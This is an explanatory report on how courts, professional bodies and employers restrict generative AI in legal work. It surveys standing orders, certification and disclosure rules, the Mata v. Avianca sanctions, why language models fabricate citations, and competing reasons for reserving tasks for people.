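# How courts, professions and firms decide which tasks are off-limits to AI

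## Who can put a task off-limits to AI, and in what form

Generative AI is software that produces text, images and other content; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Since 2023, judges, professional bodies and employers have written rules on its use in skilled work. A few forbid AI for a task altogether, but most allow it on some condition, such as telling a court about it or checking the result. American courts started early, after lawyers filed documents citing court decisions that did not exist. AI use in court papers has grown a great deal since. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when people should rely on legal AI, reports that detector-flagged AI text in a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, so the trend is more reliable than either figure.

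Several authorities can restrict the use of AI on the same piece of work. Suppose a junior lawyer at a firm wants a chatbot to write the first draft of a brief, the written argument that a lawyer files to persuade a judge. The judge could refuse any brief that AI helped to prepare. The state bar association could warn that pasting the client's facts into a public chatbot breaches the duty of confidentiality. The firm could allow only one product that it has bought. The lawyer has to satisfy all three, so the strictest rule on each point applies.

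### Where the power comes from

Judges can control the proceedings before them without a statute granting that power, which American lawyers call a court's inherent authority. A judge usually exercises it over AI through a standing order, a general instruction that applies to every case before that judge. Christopher Boyko, a federal judge in northern Ohio, cited both inherent authority and a procedural rule, Rule 11, in the *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*. Under Rule 83, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the judges of a federal district can also adopt local rules by majority vote after public notice and a chance to comment. This takes longer than one judge signing an order, but the rules apply in every courtroom in the district.

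Rule 11 matters more than any of the AI orders. It belongs to the national rules for civil cases in federal court, and it requires a lawyer of record to sign every pleading, motion or other paper. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) summarizes what the signer certifies:

- the paper serves no improper purpose;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a non-frivolous case for changing the law;
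- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will.

The duty to verify a filing applies regardless of who or what wrote the draft. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed a chatbot's made-up citations. The court did not need an AI rule. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it based the sanctions on Rule 11 and its inherent power, and faulted the lawyers for failing to verify the citations. State courts have their own versions of Rule 11, and New York's signing rule binds self-represented litigants as well as attorneys.

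Relying on a lawyer's signature has a weakness. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing commits them to.

A court can punish disobedience directly. The sanctions listed in Boyko's order are striking the document from the record, financial penalties, contempt and dismissal of the lawsuit. Dismissal is an odd penalty for a lawyer's misconduct, since the client loses the case.

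Professional bodies get their power from licensing. State laws allow only licensed people to practice law, and the authority that grants a license can suspend or revoke it. State medical boards have the same power over doctors. Some Texas county courts also cite licensing in their AI orders. They note that the makers of AI systems hold no Texas law license, and Gray County requires a human lawyer licensed in Texas to verify whatever the software contributed.

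A bar association's advice is weaker than a license condition. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, a voluntary national body, issued Formal Opinion 512, which applied lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candor to generative tools. The opinion is advisory, but it gains force when a state's disciplinary authority enforces those duties, with penalties from a reprimand to disbarment. Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* warns New York litigators that a single AI-generated falsehood in a filing can lead to court sanctions, an order to pay the other side's fees, and possibly discipline. Lawyers can also be disciplined over advice and contracts that no judge ever sees, but self-represented litigants can't be, because they have no law license.

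An employer has the clearest authority to put a task off-limits, since it owns the computers, controls the data and directs the staff. The best-documented example here comes from a court system acting as an employer. The interim policy published with the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) covers everything that judges and staff do on a court-owned device, and all court work on any device, including their own. Nobody may use generative AI for that work before completing a training course. The policy specifies no penalties, which leaves the ordinary means of enforcement. For most employers, those are a warning, loss of access and eventually dismissal. An employer cannot strike a brief or suspend a license, and its rules apply only to the people who work for it. When dealing with them, it can usually act faster and with less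 explanation than a court or a licensing board.

### From a ban to a reminder

The strictest form is an outright ban. Boyko's order bars lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI "in the preparation of any filing", though it exempts information from legal databases such as Westlaw and search engines such as Google. Judge Michael Newman in southern Ohio has a similar ban, which, according to Yeary (2026), also exempts Microsoft's office software. Lakewood Municipal Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from a court near Cleveland, also bans anyone in the courtroom from using AI to record or transcribe proceedings.

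Such bans are rare. A committee advising New York's courts considered and rejected one in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). It reasoned that AI is now built into so much ordinary software that people can use it without knowing, and that a ban would also rule out many legitimate uses. The exemptions listed in the Ohio orders tend to support this reasoning.

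A less strict rule can let AI help with the work but reserve the final decision for a person. The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted such a rule for the state's district judges in July 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the policy bars judges from using generative tools for decision-making or legal reasoning, but lets courts use them for administration and translation if someone verifies the output. AI is completely banned from the reserved part of the job, but this is harder to enforce than a ban on the whole task, because a judge who reads only an AI summary of the evidence has already let the software determine which facts to weigh.

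An approved-tools list limits which AI products people may use but leaves most tasks open. The list attached to New York's interim policy in October 2025 included Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant for the court system's developers, a translation program and the free version of ChatGPT. It prohibited paid ChatGPT subscriptions. Any generative product not on the list is forbidden until the technology division approves it.

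A certification rule requires a signed statement, usually that a person has checked the AI's output. Judge Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued an early and much-discussed one in 2023. According to Reason's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, lawyers had to attest either that generative AI drafted no part of the filing, or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The Texas Lawbook reported that Starr would strike filings from lawyers who left the certificate out. The federal court for western North Carolina also calls its requirement a certification, but it is a partial ban, because the lawyer must certify that no AI was used in researching the document, except for AI embedded in traditional research tools.

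A disclosure rule requires only that users say they used AI, not that they vouch for the quality of the result. Canada's Federal Court requires a one-sentence declaration in the first paragraph of any document that contains AI-generated content. A section of the Cook County court in Illinois also requires disclosure when AI was used to edit a document or to analyze the opponent's. Many American orders combine disclosure with certification. New York's committee saw little use in disclosure by itself, reasoning that if the signer has checked the paper properly, the judge has no reason to ask how it was first drafted.

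In the loosest form, a court only reminds people of duties they already have. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since June 1, 2026, takes this form. It makes it state policy that courts should neither prohibit AI in preparing court papers nor require people to disclose it. It encourages judges who still want their own rule to adopt a model text, under which anyone who signs a paper certifies that they have reviewed it for fabricated material. The courts' advisory committee described this certification as "implicit in the act of signing", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026). The model text is therefore close to a certification requirement, but it adds no form to fill in. Some judges do even less. *Standing Orders* (Brown, Walters and colleagues,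 2024) cites a federal judge in Illinois who only pointed lawyers to the existing federal rules.

"Loose" describes how much AI use a rule permits, not the penalty for errors. A New York lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing faces much the same sanctions under the reminder as a lawyer elsewhere would under a certification rule.

### Banning a task, a tool or the data

A rule can also restrict the task, the tool or the data. In late November 2026, a federal judge in Illinois barred lawyers from using AI to formulate answers on the spot in court (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). That ban covers the task, so it applies whichever chatbot a lawyer uses. An approved-tools list restricts which tools people may use, while a data rule restricts only what they may type in or upload.

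The New York State Unified Court System's interim policy has all these layers. Suppose a court employee wants a summary of a brief that a party has filed. ChatGPT's free version is on the approved list, but the employee may not upload the brief to it, because the policy forbids putting any filed document into a program that does not run on a private model, meaning one that the court system controls and that shares no data with a public model. The ban covers even public documents, because a judge might seal the case later. Copilot Chat runs on a private model, so the employee may upload the brief there but must then review the summary. A supervisor can still forbid using it for this task, since approval of a product means only that it is technically safe.

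These differences affect how long a restriction is likely to last. The data problem goes away once the employer buys a private version of the software, while a ban on a task stays until somebody decides the task no longer needs a person.

Careless drafting can make it unclear which tools a rule covers. UNC Law Library points out that many court orders refer to "AI" when they seem to mean generative AI. Legal databases have used other kinds of AI to rank search results for decades, so a lawyer who must disclose "any use of AI" may have to disclose an ordinary Westlaw search. Brown and colleagues had raised a similar doubt in February 2024 about research services that use AI to write case summaries. Boyko's exemption for search engines arguably covers an AI-written summary at the top of a Google results page, even though the same sentences from a chatbot would break the ban.

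### How a language model invents a citation

Most of the court rules above respond to one kind of error, the fabricated citation, which refers to a decision that does not exist or combines the name of one case with the number of another. Computer scientists call such confident falsehoods hallucinations.

A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train on an enormous amount of text until it can predict which word is likely to come next. An American case citation has a very regular form: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number and a year. The training text contains huge numbers of these, so the model learns the form thoroughly. But no pattern connects the names to the volume and page, so the model can learn that link only from texts that mention the case. Unlike a famous decision, an obscure one may appear in only one text or none,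 and the model can still produce a perfectly formed citation for it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalized this intuition in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compared how often a model generates errors with how often it would missort statements as valid or invalid, given a mixture that is half true and half random error. They proved that the first rate is at least about twice the second, less two correction terms. One correction is small when each question has many possible wrong answers for every right one, and the other when the model's probabilities match its training data reasonably well. Facts without a pattern are hard to sort, so they are also hard to generate correctly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Citations to little-read decisions seem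 to be facts of the same kind.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model tuned to score well will guess. Kalai and colleagues asked one leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

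How far hallucination can be fixed is debatable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, and evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. The proof does not establish how often a product will invent a case in an ordinary brief, and better training could make that rare.

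Connecting the model to a legal database helps. In the common design, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search first pulls documents from the database, and the model then uses them to write an answer. The search may return a decision that is irrelevant or that a higher court has since overturned. The model may also misstate what a real decision held, or fill a gap with something from its training. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false answers from both companies' products, although LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The results apply to the products as they were in 2024. The advertised claim covered only linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence it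 is attached to.

Anyone who signs a brief therefore has to check that each cited case exists, which takes a moment in a database, and that it supports the argument, which means reading it. New York's model rule also expects users to understand their tool's capabilities and limitations. *From Process to Evidence* accepts that lawyers have adequate software for checking citations, but objects that the evidence they would need to understand their AI tools does not yet exist.

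## Reasons for reserving a task for people, and what each predicts

People who write rules on AI give several reasons for reserving a task for people, and many rules rest on more than one. The easiest way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what should happen to the rule when the AI improves. A judge who bans chatbots because they invent cases should lift the ban once they stop, but one who believes that only a person may send another person to prison has no such reason to change the rule, however much the software improves.

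### Expected harm

The most familiar worry is that AI makes mistakes and the mistakes hurt people. *From Process to Evidence* borrows a scheme from engineering and splits this risk into how often a failure happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Multiplying these gives the expected harm per task:

expected harm = error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per error

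The share of errors that reviewers miss can matter more than a tool's error rate. In a hypothetical comparison, a drafting tool makes 7 errors per 100 documents, mostly fake citations, and reviewers catch 95% of the errors, leaving 0.35 per 100 documents. A summarizing tool makes only 1 error per 100 documents, usually a missing fact, but reviewers catch just 20% of its errors, leaving 0.8 per 100 documents. If every error does the same damage, the more accurate tool does more than twice as much harm. Reviewers would have to catch 65% of its errors to match the drafting tool.

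Checking also costs money, and the alternative to AI is a person who makes mistakes too. Suppose that person makes 1 error per 100 documents, as the summarizing tool does, but that colleagues catch half of them. With invented costs, the comparison for 100 documents looks like this:

| | Errors left uncaught | Cost of work and checking | Total if each error costs $10,000 | Total if each error costs $100,000 |
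|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | 0.35 | $6,000 | $9,500 | $41,000 |
| Summarizing tool | 0.8 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $81,000 |
| Person | 0.5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |

At $10,000 per error, the summarizing tool is the cheapest option, because the light check saves more than the extra errors cost. At $100,000 per error, it is the most expensive, even though the person makes the same number of errors. A rule-maker who cared only about expected harm would therefore ban the summarizing tool from high-stakes work and allow the drafting tool.

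*From Process to Evidence* found that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the failures are or how easily a reviewer would spot them.

Scholars also dispute the comparison between machines and people. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticize the argument that machines must be an improvement because human decisions are so flawed. They reply that comparing flaws leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. A lower average error rate can also hide what happens to an individual. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one employee took the trouble to look.

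If expected harm explains which tasks are reserved for people, authorities should relax a rule once someone shows that the AI leaves fewer uncaught errors than people do. Flint, Michigan, did the opposite in 2018. According to Huq, the city gave in to pressure from residents and abandoned a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, returning to human choices that found far fewer. Flint is a single case about digging up pipes, but it counts against the view that accuracy settles these disputes.

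### How easily someone can catch the errors

A rule-maker who doesn't know a tool's error rate can often still tell how hard its output is to check. *From Process to Evidence* separates errors of commission, which appear in the text, from errors of omission, which don't. A reviewer can catch a fake citation by looking it up, but can find a missed precedent that decides the case only by redoing the research. One New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings overlook decisions of the state's Appellate Division that bind the trial court.

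Software checkers have a similar weakness. *From Process to Evidence* describes a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues in which automated systems reliably detected nonexistent cases but had trouble detecting wrong page references and misrepresented holdings.

On this reasoning, the strictest rules should cover summaries and open-ended research, and the loosest should cover work that a reviewer can compare with a record. Most of the court orders described above instead target fabricated citations, which are among the easiest errors to check. One likely explanation is that judges write rules about the errors they see, and omissions can go unnoticed.

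Rules of this kind might not loosen as AI improves. If developers remove the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and reviewers who almost never find a problem may stop looking carefully. Full checking also takes up the time the tool was supposed to save, a problem legal scholars call the verification-value paradox.

The biggest difficulty is that people often fail to catch errors even when a rule tells them to. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and objected that they were written on the assumption that people can provide this oversight. The research Green reviewed suggests that people miss an algorithm's mistakes and often overrule it when they shouldn't, and that training doesn't reliably fix either problem. Green adds that an oversight rule can make matters worse, because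 an agency may adopt a faulty tool, relying on oversight that doesn't work.

Lack of time is part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes an interview in which Green noted that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. In an extreme example, a Nevada plan for unemployment benefits would have software analyze the hearing transcript and the evidence and draft a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the aim of cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee could hardly read the transcript as well as the draft in that time.

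There are decent replies to Green. One study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the software had miscalculated it. Huq wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence yet of people trusting machine-learning tools too much, and suggested frequent audits as a remedy. Much of the evidence on oversight also concerns predictions that a reviewer cannot check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. *From Process to Evidence* observes that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it.

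That last reply works for citations but much less well for summaries. Even for citations, a duty to check does not guarantee that errors will be caught. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output.

Green would allow the tools, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case. Rule-makers who accepted this would test a human sign-off before relying on it.

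### Someone to hold responsible

A court can fine a lawyer and a medical board can suspend a doctor, but neither can punish a language model. A rule can deal with this by making a named person answer for the work. *From Process to Evidence* explains that a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for it, whatever the AI tool produced. The signature doesn't establish that relying on the AI was wise.

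The worry about responsibility dates back to at least 1976, when Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* described the fear that managers and doctors would stop feeling responsible for decisions made by programs too complex for anyone to understand. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, held that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. Buchanan also wanted programs that could show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. Under that standard, approval from someone who can't explain the program's output has little value.

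Green raises a different objection, that blame tends to fall on front-line staff, who neither built nor chose the tool, while the vendor and the agency escape it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, likewise doubts that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output, an assumption behind many current American proposals.

Making someone answerable is a good reason to require a person's signature, but it does little to justify banning AI from the work being signed. Judge Boyko's ban in Ohio is hard to explain this way, since Rule 11 already made the signer answerable for every filing. More accurate AI shouldn't end the signature requirement, but a change in the law might, for example if developers had to pay for their products' errors.

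### The legitimacy of a decision made by a person

Some people think certain decisions are wrong for a machine to make even if it makes them well. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, defended this position in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that deciding is computation, which someone can program, while choosing takes judgment, which includes emotion and other things that don't reduce to mathematics. A slide from the University of St Andrews lecture *What computers shouldn't do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions Weizenbaum would keep from computers.

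In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) argued that a computer necessarily learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, had read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum denied this and repeated that there was no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could reach.

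Psychotherapy was the main example. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with a machine therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost by it. The fear was that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as objects.

Buchanan summarized the book as arguing that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because language can't capture some human experience. On this argument, it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

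Buchanan doubted the opening premise, since treating people as anonymous is sometimes right, as in voting. Taken to its extreme, the argument would also rank the worst human decision-maker above the best program. Weizenbaum told scientists to refuse work when an "inner voice" said it was wrong, but others have no way to check that judgment.

Huq cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who said it was easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq suggests that welfare applicants, who often face stigma, might feel the same about a machine. The Woebot reports weaken Weizenbaum's claim about how patients would see themselves but don't refute it, because a patient can feel comfortable and still come away with a poorer idea of what a person is.

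Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, looks like Weizenbaum's principle in legal form. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Huq points out that people design every algorithm and choose its training data, so people are always involved to some extent. The right therefore has an effect only if it requires a person to step in after the machine has assessed the individual.

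Huq then examines four possible justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it in general:

- **Accuracy.** Machines can sometimes classify and predict with fewer errors than people, so the law should encourage better machines. The US Supreme Court has also avoided recognizing a personal right to a correct decision, even in death-penalty cases.
- **The interests of the person affected**, such as taking part in the decision and hearing reasons. Human minds are opaque too, and Huq concludes that these interests don't add up to a general right to a human decision.
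- **Individual treatment.** A machine may judge someone by statistics about other people, but human officials also generalize, and a machine can take individual evidence into account.
- **Effects on society.** A human step may slow the state down, or leave room for the law to develop. Huq thinks that an individual right is a clumsy way to get these benefits, because it depends on scattered people choosing to use it.

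Huq's argument about individual treatment contains a useful exception for punishment. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence, because the friend would have noticed if the screen were another color. Statistics may be good enough for predictions, but they are a poor basis for punishing someone for a past act. If punishment doesn't depend on what a person actually did, it won't deter anyone. Huq still doesn't derive an individual right from this, since deterrence is the state's interest and most government uses of machine learning at the time were predictions.

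Huq reserves many court decisions for people on the practical ground that machine learning at the time couldn't handle questions with a moral element. That is a much weaker barrier than Weizenbaum's. Huq was writing about tools that predict an outcome from past data, whereas a current language model can write a reasoned opinion on a moral question. If that opinion deserves any authority, which is a separate question, Huq's argument should reserve fewer decisions for people, but Weizenbaum's would be unaffected.

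Later writers have mostly followed Huq in doubting the right as it stands. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to protect human agency by other means. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may one day prefer government decisions made by AI. Gaps in its philosophical justification may not defeat the right, though. Shany (2023) examines how lawmakers have justified new human rights and lists broad political support among the justifications, alongside moral claims and analysis of the problem. Surveys can measure how many people object to AI decisions on moral grounds.

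Judging is the hardest case. Paar (2026) argues that AI judges would require a radical rethinking of the judiciary's role in a democracy. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes halfway arrangements in which an AI assists a judge like a permanent law clerk, or handles minor cases subject to appeal to a person. Crootof cites the law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, who explain in their work on AI judging why this division of labor might not last.

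Re and Solow-Niederman contrast "equitable justice", in which a judge uses moral discretion in the individual case, with "codified justice", which applies standard rules uniformly. AI is good at codified justice. As it makes uniform decisions easy to produce, they expect people to value uniformity more and to notice the biases of human judges. Legislators may then rewrite laws so that AI can apply them. For example, they might replace the phrase "malignant heart" in a murder statute, which is hard to automate, with something measurable. Jury service, which gives ordinary people a share in governing, could also shrink.

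On Weizenbaum's principle, better AI gives no reason to hand over a verdict, but Re and Solow-Niederman give a reason to expect that people will abandon the principle. Evidence could still refute a narrower prediction, that people will keep objecting to a machine's verdict after they learn that it is more accurate than a judge's, and will object much less to AI help with scheduling or translation. If their objections disappear as soon as accuracy improves, they were worried about errors.

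### Confidentiality

A lawyer who pastes a client's secrets into a public chatbot has disclosed them to an outside company, however good the answer is. New York's policy for court staff, described above, guards against such disclosure. The law may reduce the risk in some places, as *From Process to Evidence* notes that at least one New York court has given conditional protection to a litigant's prompts as trial preparation material.

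Lawyers and doctors already entrust secrets to email providers, cloud storage and human translators, so confidentiality justifies a special rule for AI only if AI poses some extra danger, such as a developer training its next model on what users type. A secure private system solves the data problem. If an employer buys one and keeps the ban, or bans AI even for work without sensitive data, it has some other motive.

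### Keeping human skills

A person who hands a task to a machine gets less practice at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained that automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases, which they are now out of practice at handling. Green makes a related point about the people who oversee algorithms. At a law firm, junior lawyers who never research a question themselves may later be unable to tell when the AI has missed something.

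People have given up many skills without much regret, and few miss looking up cases in printed digests. A skill is worth protecting only if someone will need it when AI fails, or to check its work. Rules meant to protect such skills should therefore treat trainees more strictly than experienced staff, or require regular practice without AI. A ban that applies equally to a first-year associate and a partner with thirty years' experience probably has a different purpose.

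Better AI could, for a while, strengthen the case for reserving tasks to keep people in practice. As a tool becomes more reliable, people get less practice and are less prepared for its remaining errors. The case for these rules holds until nobody needs the human skill.

### Protecting a profession's income

Economists have long suspected that professions restrict competition for their own benefit. A license limits who may sell a service, which reduces supply and raises the price. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that medical licensing did this, and that doctors' control over entry benefited doctors more than patients. The gains go to a small group with a strong reason to lobby, while millions of customers each lose a little.

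A profession has an interest in using AI and in keeping outsiders from using it to compete. Suppose a contract takes $800 of a lawyer's time and AI cuts that to $100. Lawyers would like to use the AI themselves, but would not want a software company to sell the same contract directly to the public for $120. If a profession is protecting its income, we should therefore expect it to let members use AI freely while stopping outsiders from offering the service. Competition among lawyers would probably still lower their fees, but by less than if anyone could enter the market.

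The standard defense of licensing is that customers can't easily judge quality. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart, and named licensing as one remedy. Someone who needs a lawyer may not know whether a contract written by AI is sound, so excluding outsiders can protect the customer as well as the profession. The two motives are hard to separate in practice. For example, Huq mentions a nurses' union campaign that urged patients to demand human medical judgment over technological assessment, which is equally consistent with concern for patients and concern for jobs.

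As AI improves, it becomes easier to tell whether a profession's rule protects consumers or the profession's income. Once an AI service is demonstrably as safe as a licensed professional, consumer protection no longer justifies keeping it out, but the threat to the profession's income is greater than ever. A rule that gets stricter at that point is good evidence of self-interest. Income explains much less about the rules set by judges, who earn a salary regardless of who drafts the briefs, or by employers, who usually gain when work gets cheaper.

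### The predictions side by side

A single ban can fit several of these reasons, so how a rule-maker responds when the AI, its security or the law changes is better evidence of why the task is reserved than the ban itself.

| Reason | Work to keep with people | Should better AI move the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | High-stakes work where AI costs more than a person, counting uncaught errors and checking | Yes, once the AI's total cost falls below the person's |
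| Catching errors | Summaries, open-ended research and other work where omissions leave no trace | Only if errors become easier to see; subtler errors could justify a stricter rule |
| Responsibility | The final approval and signature | No, though a change in who is liable could |
| Legitimacy | Binding decisions about people, such as verdicts and sentences | No for Weizenbaum; yes for Huq, if AI can handle moral questions |
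| Confidentiality | Work with sensitive data, when the AI runs on an outside system | No, but a secure private system should |
| Human skills | Tasks that trainees learn from, and regular practice for everyone else | Toward stricter rules at first, then away once nobody needs the skill |
| Professional income | Services that outsiders could sell with AI | Yes, toward stricter rules as competition grows |

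## Court rules for lawyers and self-represented litigants

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. When Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, Mata's lawyers replied with a brief citing decisions that nobody else could find. One of the lawyers had done the research with ChatGPT, and when he asked it whether a case was real, he got the answer yes. Judge Kevin Castel found that six of the decisions appeared to be bogus, as did the quotations and citations in them. In June 2023 he fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

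Judge Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that lawyers may properly use a reliable AI tool for help. He punished the lawyers in the case largely because they stood by the decisions they had cited after the court questioned whether those decisions existed. *Mata* still became the standard example in arguments for special AI rules.

Other judges acted before the fine was imposed. The New York Times reported the case on May 27, Judge Starr in northern Texas issued the first standing order on generative AI three days later, and three more federal judges had issued orders by June 8 (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023, *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*).

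Starr gave two reasons for his certification rule. The first was that chatbots invent things, "even quotes and citations", and may be biased. The second was that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law and represent their clients, while the people who program AI swear no such oath, so the systems "hold no allegiance to any client, the rule of law", or the truth. He thought AI was fine for form divorces, requests for an opponent's documents, spotting errors and predicting a judge's questions at oral argument, but not for legal briefing.

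The first reason, that AI makes errors, should stop applying as the tools improve. Starr allowed for this by letting anyone who believed a platform was accurate and reliable enough for briefing ask for permission and explain why. The second reason, that AI has no allegiance to the client, would still apply to a perfectly accurate tool, but it's weak. A law book has no allegiance to the client either, and the lawyer who signs the brief does. Starr also accepted AI-drafted text once a person had checked it, which makes sense as a remedy for errors but not for disloyalty.

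Other judges adopted the loyalty argument anyway. Judge Kacsmaryk, in the same district, copied Starr's text nearly word for word. A bankruptcy court in Oklahoma quoted it, and Judge Soto in Arizona used the same phrases in a September 2023 order. Judges copied a good deal from each other in that first year, so fewer judges had thought the problem through for themselves than had issued orders.

### What the orders require

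The early rules differ in whom they cover, what they require and why.

| Court or judge | Date | What filers must do | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 394th District Court, west Texas | June 2023 | Have a Texas-licensed lawyer verify everything generative AI contributed | AI is unreliable and biased, and its makers hold no law license |
| Judge Vaden, US Court of International Trade | June 2023 | Name the program and the passages it drafted; certify that no confidential information leaked | Confidentiality |
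| Federal court for eastern Missouri | August 2023 | Self-represented litigants: draft nothing with generative AI | None |
| Federal court for Hawaii | November 2023 | Declare any "unverified source", and confirm that the material is not fictitious | Fake citations, from AI or from people |
| Judge Coleman, northern Illinois | April 2024 | Draft no legal memoranda with AI, and don't cite AI as authority | None |

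The Missouri ban appears to cover only self-represented litigants, though people sometimes list it as a ban for everyone. The court put it on its web page for self-represented litigants, under a heading that names them. It mentions lawyers only in the next sentence, where it reminds both groups that they are responsible for what they file. So a lawyer in St. Louis could apparently draft a complaint with ChatGPT, while an unrepresented opponent could not. The court may have reasoned that people without legal training can't check the output and that no licensing body can discipline them, but they also benefit most from a free drafting tool.

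The west Texas order allows both lawyers and self-represented litigants to use AI if a Texas-licensed lawyer verifies the result. A lawyer can do that alone, but a self-represented litigant would have to find a lawyer. Most people who represent themselves do so because they can't afford one, so the certification rule effectively bans them from using AI.

Judge Coleman's one-sentence rule covers memoranda, the documents in which parties argue the law, but not complaints or research. It doesn't define AI. Read literally, it would apply to using a grammar checker to rewrite a paragraph.

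Judge Vaden's order suits its purpose best. The Court of International Trade hears customs and trade disputes, and the briefs often contain companies' business secrets. Vaden worried that a chatbot's owner could keep whatever a lawyer typed into it, and noted that companies such as Samsung had barred their own staff from using chatbots for this reason. The certificate is therefore about leaks, and Vaden didn't ask anyone to check citations. A firm with a secure private system can easily sign it, as it should be able to under a confidentiality rule. Two of Vaden's colleagues issued versions of the order in March 2024.

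Hawaii's judges targeted unreliable text whether AI or a person wrote it. Their term "unverified sources" covers briefs bought online from paid writers who don't tailor them to the case, and the judges noted that human authors had also submitted fictitious citations. Filers need no declaration if they can find all their sources on Westlaw, Lexis or a similar service.

### Who has to disclose

Disclosure rules vary even more. Judge Baylson in Philadelphia, one of the first to act, requires filers to disclose AI used "in any way" in preparing a paper, and to certify every citation to the law or the record. Judge Soto wanted a separate notice listing, by page and line, the passages that AI had drafted. In San Francisco, Magistrate Judge Kang told lawyers to keep records so they could show the court which text came from AI.

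Judge Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in Manhattan, adopted a rule in October 2025 that distinguishes between preparing a document and drafting it. A party who uses generative AI to prepare a document must disclose it, and a party who uses it for drafting must also certify that someone independently reviewed the drafted parts. Using AI for research doesn't require certification. The law firm Ropes & Gray includes the rule in its online tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. The firm's lawyers had some trouble working out whether a party who used AI only for research must still disclose it, and the question would probably be harder for someone without a lawyer.

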